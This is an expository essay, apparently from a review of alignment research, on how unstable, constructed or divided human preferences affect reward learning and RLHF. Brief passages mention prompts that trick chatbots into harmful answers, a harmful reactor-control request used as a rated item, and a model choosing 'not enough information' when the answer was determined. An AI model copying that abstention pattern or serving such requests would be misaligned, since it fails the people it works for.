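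Abstentions may disappear if language models answer in people's place. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave the kidney dilemmas to models from 2024 and 2025. The models rarely abstained, whether the option was to flip a coin or to give an answer such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". Training smaller models on the answers from the second kidney study made them abstain more often, but mostly on the wrong questions, and they missed more than 75% of the cases in which people had abstained.

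*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) found a related problem in somewhat newer models. When a person's stated preferences left a question open, models including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet often gave a definite answer anyway. An explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but Claude also chose it when the stated preferences determined the answer.

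## What people answer when asked again

Someone who gives a definite answer can be as unsure as someone who abstains. They may answer "A" today and "B" next week, and an agent that asks only once can't detect the change. Response stability is the share of times a person gives their most common answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who picks A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%, and with two options the minimum is 50%.

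### Ten sessions of kidney choices

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Nobody could choose to flip a coin, as some people could in the earlier kidney studies. Each session had 60 questions, and six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and randomly swapped which patient was on the left, so someone who always clicked on the left would have a stability of not much more than 50%.

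Study One described patients by four features. Study Two used five and showed each repeated pair twice per session. After leaving out people who gave fewer than 300 answers, the researchers analysed 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two.

In Study Two, stability was about 99% on the three repeated pairs that nearly everyone agreed about, and between 86% and 88% on the three that divided people. In Study One, stability was 90% on the only pair that clearly divided people. Only 5 of the 52 people in Study Two were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

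### Close calls or changing standards

Much of this wavering fits random error on close calls. In the Boltzmann model, a stability of 99% corresponds to a scaled gap of about 4.6, and one of 86% to a gap of about 1.8. Response times also fit this explanation. On each of the three divisive pairs, people took a median of 8 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 6 seconds when they gave it. Careless clicking would probably have made the unusual answers faster. People in Study Two also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain little of the wavering.

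Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how close each decision was. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to each person's answers to find how much weight they gave each feature, such as years of life gained, and used the weights to compute a priority score for each patient. On the divisive pairs, people's answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43).

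This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores came from the same people's answers. The repeated pairs made up a fifth of each session in Study Two. If someone gives different answers to one of those pairs, the model will tend to give the two patients similar scores for that reason alone.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, by estimating each person's weights only from pairs that did not repeat. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, and they still did so more often when the estimated difference between the two options was small. But the formula for this difference does not rescale the weights, so someone who is careless about everything gets small weights and appears to find every pair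 close. Boerstler and colleagues did rescale them, so the two studies together are fairly good evidence that people change their answers more often when the choice is close.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for changing standards by comparing whole sessions. They fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions and used it to predict every possible comparison, of which Study Two had 5.76 million. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of comparisons. They then simulated a person who always follows a fixed rule, such as giving the kidney to whoever has waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Models fitted to this person's sessions agreed on about 89%. The researchers take the difference as evidence that real people change how they decide.

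But the invented person never makes a mistake. A real person with fixed standards and ordinary random errors would also produce models that agree less, because each model learns from only about 60 noisy answers. So the difference of nine percentage points could come from random error, changing standards or both. A fairer comparison would give the invented person the same error rate as the real ones.

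Ordinary random error should not make sessions a week apart differ more than sessions a day apart, so a difference that grows with time suggests that people's standards are changing. In the 2025 study, session models agreed less as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was small (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues also looked at the 153 people whose answers and session models were both less stable than the median. For this group, in three of four tests, a model trained on one session made more mistakes the further ahead it had to predict. Some people's standards therefore seem to have drifted.

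Even when people's answers really drift, their values may not have changed. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. An agent should trust the later answers if they had worked it out and the earlier ones if they were tired, but their choices look the same either way.

People may be even less consistent when they judge AI outputs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 59% of the 29 where they had first called one response only slightly better. By comparison, someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, as on the kidney pairs, would give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. Ten people are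 too few for a firm comparison, but the result suggests that a single answer can be weak evidence even of the annotator's own view.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Random error and changing standards can explain changed answers only if people have a preference to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have none. He studied interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and many of the others answered at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and suggest that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

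Other findings supported him. People's first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If opinions had drifted steadily, the first answers would have been worse predictors. People who had brought up an issue without prompting also gave much more consistent answers about it.

But random error can produce the same figures. If 30% of people have firm opinions and 70% pick one of two sides at random, 65% will take the same side twice. The same is true if everyone has an opinion and reports it correctly 77% of the time. Three interviews can't distinguish these explanations, since both predict that 47.5% of people will take the same side all three times. Both also predict that first answers are as useful as second ones. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* analysed the same interviews and rejected the claim that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes,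 partly because people who have attitudes can still give different answers over time.

More repetitions can separate the two explanations, and the kidney study has up to 20 per person. The table compares people's stability on the three divisive pairs with two simple predictions that both give an average stability of about 86%.

| | Stability below 70% | 70% to 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First divisive pair | 16% of people | 47% | 36% |
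| Second divisive pair | 15% | 58% | 27% |
| Third divisive pair | 15% | 44% | 42% |
| Prediction if two thirds never waver and one third toss coins | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Prediction if everyone gives their usual answer 86% of the time | 1% | 94% | 5% |

The figures are approximate because the published breakdown counts 55 people instead of 52, and the predictions assume that everyone answered 20 times. Even so, neither prediction is close to the results. On each pair, the largest group answered too consistently to be choosing at random, but still changed their answers sometimes. Only about one person in six fell below 70%, where most people choosing at random would be. The pattern fits a group in which nearly everyone leans toward one option or the other, some strongly and some weakly.

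Non-attitudes therefore seem uncommon in this study, though they may be more common elsewhere, because choosing who gets a kidney probably engages people more than answering a question about housing policy. The analysis also left out 30 of Study Two's 82 recruits because they answered too few questions, and people with no view may have been the most likely to drop out.

Stable answers don't prove that a preference existed before the first question. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score when rating each separately. They also choose differently when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Someone in the kidney study could have decided in the first session that dependents matter most, then applied that rule for two weeks.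 Their answers would be perfectly stable, but a different first question might have led to a different rule.

### Four types of answer from annotators

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the work of Converse and Slovic to RLHF in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that developers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before working out how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer:

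| Type | What produces the answer | Typical sign | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no preference but has to answer | Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a judgement on the spot | The answer changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
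| Measurement artifact | The task fails, for example because the annotator did not read the response | A score that makes no sense for the content | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | The answer stays much the same across times and wordings | Train on it |

They repeat, reword and reorder questions, and also check whether an annotator is consistent across different questions about the same value. For repeated two-option questions, they count how often an annotator's answers match and treat a rate near 50% as a sign of non-attitudes. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator. That is enough to catch most people who answer at random, but about 6% of them will still match on 14 or more of 20 items. It is also too few to measure an annotator's reliability precisely.

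The researchers tried their scheme on PRISM, a dataset in which people score AI responses. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored an ordinary reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Someone could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

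These examples show that annotators sometimes give very unstable scores, but not how often. The researchers selected inconsistent cases, so the 57% they call non-attitudes is not an estimate for all annotations. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They counted all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, as non-attitudes, largely because they saw no basis for a preference, but an annotator who had just seen a warmer greeting might see one.

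PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100, gives better evidence about wording. The researchers considered three pairs of prompts to be the same request in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. On average, people rated the first version 15 points higher. Some may have seen a real difference between the requests, but it is hard to think of one that would justify a difference of 100 points.

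### Does a noise model already cover this?

Random-utility models, such as Bradley-Terry, already allow for inconsistent answers. If someone picks A 75% of the time, the model learns a weak preference for A, whether the person recalled the preference or constructed it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat constructed preferences. They object that the model can't distinguish constructed preferences from answers with no preference behind them, or from answers that change with the wording or the order of the options.

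The first part of their objection is only somewhat convincing. A person with no preference behaves like someone with a scaled gap of zero, and a model that estimates reliability separately for each person and topic could learn to ignore them. A simpler model that pools everyone would misread their answers. If 30% of people firmly prefer clicks and 70% toss a coin, 65% of answers favour clicks. The happy-people agent would infer that everyone slightly prefers clicks, with a scaled gap of 0.6, when a minority care a great deal and the rest not at all.

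Suppose one wording of a question leads 75% of people to choose the click and an equivalent wording leads 75% to choose the smile. If the agent always uses the first wording, more answers will make it more confident of "click", and nothing in those answers will reveal the problem. A noise model could account for the effect of wording, but only if somebody varies the wording when collecting the data.

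Ghafouri and colleagues also argue against inattention as the explanation for the inconsistencies, since these persist among annotators who pass attention checks, and vary with the content and the wording. They defend the cost of repeated questions on the grounds that repeating 5% of items adds only about 5% to the budget. They accept that nobody yet knows how common non-attitudes are in RLHF data generally, or whether filtering them out produces better reward models.

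### Whom a filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency biases verdicts towards leniency, so it won't cancel out like random error.

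However, the measure behind this result does not involve asking anyone the same question twice. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of the same person's ratings:

inconsistency = variance within the theme / average variance in random groups

A high score may just mean that an annotator sees differences between prompts on the same theme. Suppose one annotator rates all five prompts about privacy 90, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because some are much more dangerous than others. If both rate prompts on other themes in much the same way, the second annotator looks less consistent and more lenient, even though both might give exactly the same ratings if asked again. The filter could therefore be removing the people who pay the most attention to detail, which might also explain why the remaining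 annotators are stricter.

Some verdicts would also change no matter which annotators a developer removed. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the researchers used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when they used only the less consistent half. Removing a random half would show how many changes to expect from using a different group of people.

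A filter based on real repetition would avoid the first problem, but it could still remove people who waver for good reason. Suppose the happy-people agent asks ten people several times to choose between a click and a smile. Four always choose the click, and six go back and forth because they think both matter. If the agent removes the six, it loses its best evidence that the question is close and becomes almost certain of "click", because the remaining answers are unanimous. Dropping the coin votes in the earlier kidney study exaggerated the majority in a similar way.

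It would be safer to judge annotators by how they answer easy questions. Someone who contradicts themselves about two patients who differ only in that one will live 20 years longer is probably not paying attention, but someone who does so only on divisive pairs may be paying close attention. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly suggest that one way to set the threshold for inconsistency is to measure how much attentive people's ratings vary on clear cases. They also suggest giving inconsistent answers less weight instead of excluding them. But even a lower weight is a mistake if the answers vary because the options are close, since the agent then needs to learn that variation.

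### Choosing questions while preferences change

An agent that uses active learning, choosing each question based on earlier answers, has a further problem if people change their minds. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who answered up to 50 questions and changed what they valued after 10, 20 or 30. Some narrowed their attention to one feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new values. The researchers compared asking random questions with two active methods, one that chose the questions its current model was least sure about and a Bayesian one that chose questions by information gain.

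Before the change, both active methods learned faster than random questioning. Afterwards, the result depended on how many features the options had and how late the change came. With five features and a change after 10 questions, the Bayesian method was ahead again within about 10 more questions when people had narrowed their attention to their most important feature. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to learn a preference the person no longer had, and the old answers still influenced both the model and the choice of new questions.

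The simulations also compared two kinds of inconsistency in people whose average preferences stayed the same. In one, the person judges both options by fixed weights and makes a random error in comparing them, so they answer "A" if

w · (A − B) + ε > 0

Here w is the list of weights, which measure how much each feature matters to the person, A − B is the difference between the options on each feature, and ε is the error. The second kind of inconsistency has no ε. Instead, the person draws slightly different weights for each question, around the same average. The Bayesian method did better than random questions with the first kind of inconsistency, even when errors were large. With the second kind, neither active method did better than random questions in most cases.

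Under the formula, a larger difference between the options should make the error matter less when the weights are fixed. If the weights themselves vary, doubling every difference doubles both the gap and the error, so the answer is no more reliable. An agent choosing informative questions therefore needs to know whether people are misjudging close calls or applying different standards each time.

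If people do change their minds, the agent can give older answers less weight. Suppose someone answers "A" ten times, then comes to prefer smiles and starts answering "B", with each answer worth 2 in log-odds. An agent that weights all answers equally needs ten "B"s to return to even odds. If it multiplies its log-odds by 0.9 before adding each new answer, five "B"s are enough to make it favour "smile". But if the person's preference never changed and they only make occasional errors, this discount wastes evidence, because the combined weight of all the answers never exceeds that of ten undiscounted ones, however many the agent collects.

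## What disagreement between people shows

Two people can each give the same answer every time and still disagree with each other. When the happy-people agent asks many people whether a click without a smile (A) is better than a smile without a click (B), a split in their answers can have at least four sources:

| Source | Example | What should shrink the split |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | People who prefer clicks press the wrong button | Asking again, or more care |
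| Different readings | Some take "better" to mean better for the survey, others better for the person | A clearer question |
| Different values | Everyone understands the question, but some care more about clicks and others about smiles | Only a change of mind |
| An unsettled case | Nothing about "make people happy" favours A or B, so people choose on other grounds | A decision about what the phrase should cover |

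Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. They recommend removing the noise and keeping the signal. This works when people disagree because of carelessness or different values, but when they interpret the instructions differently, their disagreement can be noise or signal. They may have skimmed the instructions, or they may have read them carefully and found two sensible meanings.

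### When a split looks like indifference

Suppose half of all people always choose A and the other half always choose B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's answers learns a reward gap of log(0.5/0.5) = 0, because 50% choose A. It would learn the same gap if everyone found A and B equally good. The agent would then treat the two outcomes as interchangeable, although every person firmly prefers one of them.

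A better formula would not help. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, study an agent that gets one forced answer from each anonymous person. Three very different groups can give it the same data:

| | Two firm groups | Everyone wavers | Everyone would rather abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different people disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
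| One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Share who abstain if they can | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The agent sees only the first two rows, which are identical for all three groups. The other two rows separate them, so the agent has to ask some people twice and let some people abstain. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated questions reveal how much of the disagreement lasts:

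lasting disagreement = 2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

This equals 1 when people split into two equal groups that always give opposite answers, and 0 when everyone has the same chance of choosing a given answer. In the text-summarising project where researchers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, it could be between 0 and 0.54, depending on how often each researcher would have contradicted themselves if asked again.

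If people remember a mistaken answer and repeat it, the mistake counts as lasting disagreement. So does a consistent misreading of the question, so asking it again doesn't show whether people have different values or understood the question differently.

Rankings can also reveal hidden groups. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that when each person answers a limited number of questions, identifying people's hidden preferences takes rankings of three or more responses, because two-option comparisons are not enough however many people take part. Suppose M is a compromise between A and B, such as a faint smile and a half-finished survey. If half of people rank them A, M, B and the other half B, M, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone ranked at random. But the two groups always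 put M in the middle, while random rankings put it there only a third of the time.

### What a pooled reward computes

Few splits are exactly even, so a pooled reward usually favours one side. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out which side. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who is answering, their mood or the instructions they received. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such answers ranks options by Borda count, a score from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often.

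Borda counts can produce surprising results. Suppose 60% of people care mainly about clicks and 40% care about smiles. In a third outcome, C, the person smiles faintly and doesn't click. The first group ranks the outcomes A, B, C, with B above C because a full smile is better than a faint one. The second group ranks them B, C, A.

| Outcome | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
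|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the highest average because everyone prefers it to C. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to these answers puts B about 0.3 above A, and so predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, the reward would have favoured A. No single reward can match all three percentages, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to them, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation also follows the Borda count, so it has the same problem.

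People can also exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who care about clicks falsely say they prefer the faint smile to the full one, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

A pooled reward also leaves out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and learns from their feedback whether to mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of reward by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 1.2 units on average, but 80% of the students answer against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

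Pooling different people's answers also makes it harder to infer the strength of a preference from error rates, because an 80% majority may come from people who all have the same moderate preference and sometimes err, or from 80% who firmly prefer one option and 20% who firmly prefer the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. They also show that the pooled reward generally does rank options by their average reward if hidden context acts like ordinary random error, affecting every option independently and to the same degree. Pooling therefore works much better when people disagree through carelessness than when they have different values.

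### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should output a distribution for each response instead of a single number. The distribution is wider when people's answers imply different rewards because of context hidden from the model. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, without telling the model which instruction applied. In one version of the model, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in reward after training on the helpfulness answers alone, and 77% after training on the harmlessness answers alone. The figure fell to 53% when they combined the two sets, so the model's output showed that relevant context was missing.

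The spread can also make a model more cautious. The researchers collected prompts that trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and checked how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. A standard model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a distributional model that judged each response by the low end of its distribution. The distributional model was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66% compared with 68%).

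But a wide distribution doesn't show why people disagree, because the theory counts both random errors and differences in values as hidden context. The agent learns only where to look for an explanation.

### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for explanations of disagreement between annotators in two datasets of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the responses in each of 12,000 pairs. Excluding pairs where none had more than a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

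The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements into ten causes, several of which could apply to the same pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

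The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is ambiguous. One response described the database server's qualities, and the other imitated its command line. Annotators who disagreed about these responses may have had the same values but read the prompt differently.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the responses without asking the annotators. Two responses usually differ in length or formatting, so a reader can attribute a disagreement to preference even when an annotator pressed the wrong button. Repeating the questions would have shown how many of the disagreements persist.

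Their tests of reward models are more conclusive. A model that can detect divisive pairs should give them smaller reward gaps than pairs that people agree about. The researchers compared one pair of each kind at a time and measured how often the divisive pair had the smaller gap, so guessing would score 50%. Bradley-Terry models scored between 44% and 49%, even when trained on every annotator's answer rather than only the majority's. A model that learned a distribution of rewards for each response scored 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which response people preferred as well as the standard models did.

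This result differs from the example in which two groups with firm, opposing preferences produce a gap of zero, because that example assumes many answers about the same two outcomes. A reward model for language is trained on only a few answers about each pair and has to generalise from similar pairs. If most annotators prefer the longer response in other pairs, the model may give the longer response a clear lead even where people are evenly divided. So the size of the gap alone doesn't show whether people agree, are divided or are indifferent.

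### Conflicting principles and several acceptable answers

Annotators may also disagree because their instructions leave a lot to their judgement. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "alignment discretion". They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had the language model GPT-4o decide which of two responses followed each principle better. On two safety datasets, the principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of pairs, so the annotators had to decide which principle mattered more, and no principle took priority in every conflict.

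Even when the principles that applied all favoured the same response, people chose the other one 29% of the time in one dataset and 14% to 20% of the time in the other. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that may be unfair to the annotators, who had not been told to follow these 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some responses. And because the study pools each dataset's annotators, it can't show whether a principle that prevails in 70% of its conflicts has the support of 70% of people or of everyone in 70% of cases.

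People may also disagree because they have to pick one of several good answers. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three responses to each of 107 prompts about Malaysian life. Three people judged each prompt's responses and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by a majority, so a method that keeps only the most popular response would discard at least one other that most people accepted.

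The 79% figure shows that people are often willing to accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each person had accepted each response at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded responses had merit. For example, when one prompt asked about language in a private company, all three people accepted a practical answer about business, and two also accepted an answer that discussed national identity.

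Chua and colleagues illustrate their idea with the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer is 1957 if the question is about the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 if it is about the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. People forced to choose one year could split evenly even though they agree on all the facts, and a clearer question would end the disagreement.

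### Disagreement among experts

Experts can disagree a lot even with clear instructions, which suggests that carelessness and ignorance don't explain most disagreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists each score 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, from 1 to 5. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the scoring guide together and discussing practice examples. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their scores reflected differences between the responses. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most about responses to psychosis and suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to ADHD.

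Much of this disagreement was too regular to be carelessness. When rating whether a response made the chatbot's limits clear, one of the eight qualities, one psychiatrist gave 170 responses a 4, and another gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to state outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. More generally, one psychiatrist put safety first, another asked whether the response would lead someone to seek help, and the third emphasised the user's culture.

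Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists have incompatible professional values, and that more discussion would not produce a correct answer. The interviews support the first claim, but in the example about limits, the psychiatrists may also have read the scoring guide differently. If the guide had said whether a response must mention that it comes from an AI, those scores would probably have been closer, even if the psychiatrists still disagreed about what a chatbot ought to say. The study didn't test whether discussion helps, because the psychiatrists never discussed the responses they disagreed about. Some of the variation would matter less in two-option queries, because someone who scores everything a point lower still ranks the responses in the same order.

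A much larger set of medical judgements gives more support to the idea that unclear questions cause disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyse 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who decided whether chatbot responses met specific criteria. Physicians judging the same response disagreed in 22.5% of cases. For part of the data, a separate group process had already labelled which prompts lacked information or were ambiguously worded, and which had no clear answer in medicine.

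Missing information and ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance of disagreement to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). A question without a clear answer doesn't have to divide physicians, because they can agree that the response should admit uncertainty. But missing information and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it depended on the particular case in ways the researchers couldn't identify.

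### From a lasting split to indeterminacy

If experts still disagree after clear instructions and discussion, that is some evidence that nothing settles the question, because expertise, clear instructions and discussion should each reduce carelessness and misreading. None of the studies above meets all three conditions. The study of psychiatrists comes closest, but its instructions could be read in different ways, and the psychiatrists discussed only practice examples.

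Instructions can also produce agreement by changing the question. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined television violence so precisely that their coders agreed closely. The coders then put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Agreement reached this way doesn't prove that the original question had an answer.

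The main objection to inferring indeterminacy from disagreement is that each side may be certain. If some people firmly prefer clicks and others firmly prefer smiles, there is a fact about what each person wants but no fact about what the group wants. The lack of a group preference has nothing to do with whether the word "happy" is vague.

The objection is weaker if the agent asks what its designer meant by "make people happy". If some people answer "clicks" and others answer "smiles", they can't both be right. Either one side is wrong or the designer's meaning doesn't cover the case, and the agent can't tell which from how confident people are. The agent should make clear whether it is asking what people want or what somebody else meant.

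Lasting disagreement can easily arise from indeterminacy, where nothing settles the question, or from different values. It is evidence for indeterminacy only if it is more likely under indeterminacy than under different values. Abstentions are more useful evidence. Suppose 60% of people would answer "cannot say" if nothing settled the question, compared with 10% if they had different values. If five people answer independently and none abstains, the odds shift towards different values by a factor of about 58. The shift would be smaller if people often felt sure about questions that nothing settles.

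### Serving one person or many

Suppose six people out of ten firmly answer "A" and four firmly answer "B". What the agent may conclude depends on whom it serves.

If the agent serves one new person, it can use the split to start with a probability of about 60% that this person prefers clicks. It can infer little from the split about whether the person is undecided, since all ten others were sure. The agent should ask the person, and may not need many questions. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes methods that treat each person's reward as a mixture of a few shared rewards, and reports that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to find someone's mixture.

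If the agent serves people one at a time, it can aim for clicks with some and smiles with others, so their disagreement causes no conflict. If it has to choose one outcome for everyone, it can learn from the answers that 60% want clicks, but not whether 60% is enough to justify choosing clicks or whether the other 40% have more to lose.

If the ten people are instead helping the agent work out what its designer meant, the Boltzmann model with β = 2 would again make it 98% sure of "click". That is too confident if the people on each side share a reading of the question, because then their answers are not independent.

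A pooled reward hides these differences by always applying the Borda count. Freedman proposes giving each person their own reward model and having the models vote under a rule that everyone can inspect. The choice of rule can change the result. In the example with the faint smile, A would win if the models voted on two outcomes at a time, since 60% prefer it to either of the others, but the Borda count would choose B from the same preferences.

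## What an agent should do when answers do not settle

An agent often has to act before people have settled what they want. Suppose the happy-people agent has asked about clicks and smiles in every way it can, both candidates are still on its list, and it must choose one of three policies:

| Policy | Reward under "click" | Reward under "smile" | Average at even odds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
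| Clicks only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Smiles only | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Mixed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the agent maximises expected reward, it weights each candidate reward function by its probability and picks either extreme policy. If it follows the worst-case rule, it compares policies only by their lowest reward under any candidate and picks the mixed policy. The unanimity rule discards a policy only when another does better under every candidate, so here it discards none.

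Now suppose a run of coin-flip answers has wrongly made the agent 400 to 1 sure of "click". The expected reward of "clicks only" rises to 9.98, so an agent that maximizes expected reward chooses it, and earns nothing if "smile" is right. The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so it still selects the mixed policy, and the unanimity rule still discards nothing. These two rules protect the agent only while "smile" stays on the list. If the agent drops every candidate with a probability below 1%, it drops "smile" and chooses "clicks only" under all three rules.

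### Expected reward

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, defends committing fully to one candidate reward in some cases, even when another is about as likely ("Goodharting" means pushing an imperfect measure of a goal to an extreme). In his example, a robot thinks there is a 50.1% chance that it should sit on a left-hand square and a 49.9% chance that it should sit on a right-hand one, so it goes left and stays there forever. Someone who wanted it on the right would dislike the result, but would have accepted the rule beforehand if both candidates were equally likely to come out ahead, because an even chance of getting everything is better than a robot that wastes time walking back and forth.

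By the same reasoning, tossing a coin to choose between the two extreme policies earns an average of 5 under each candidate, more than the mixed policy's 4. False confidence from coin-flip answers then does no extra harm on average, because it is equally likely to favour either candidate. It does more harm when the mixed policy earns more than the coin toss. If the mixed policy earned 7 under each candidate, an agent at even odds would choose it, but an agent 400 to 1 sure of "click" would still choose "clicks only".

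Armstrong's defence works only if the right reward is among the candidates and the agent doesn't give it an unfairly low probability, as it might if it favours simple candidates and human values are complicated. The candidate rewards must also be on comparable scales and include any diminishing returns, since a world with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both.

Diminishing returns can reverse the choice between the three policies. If the agent values each reward at its square root, the mixed policy is worth 2 under each candidate, while each extreme policy averages 1.58. The agent then chooses the mixed policy until it is more than 63% sure of one candidate. This makes the agent more cautious, but doesn't protect it if it wrongly favors one candidate by 400 to 1.

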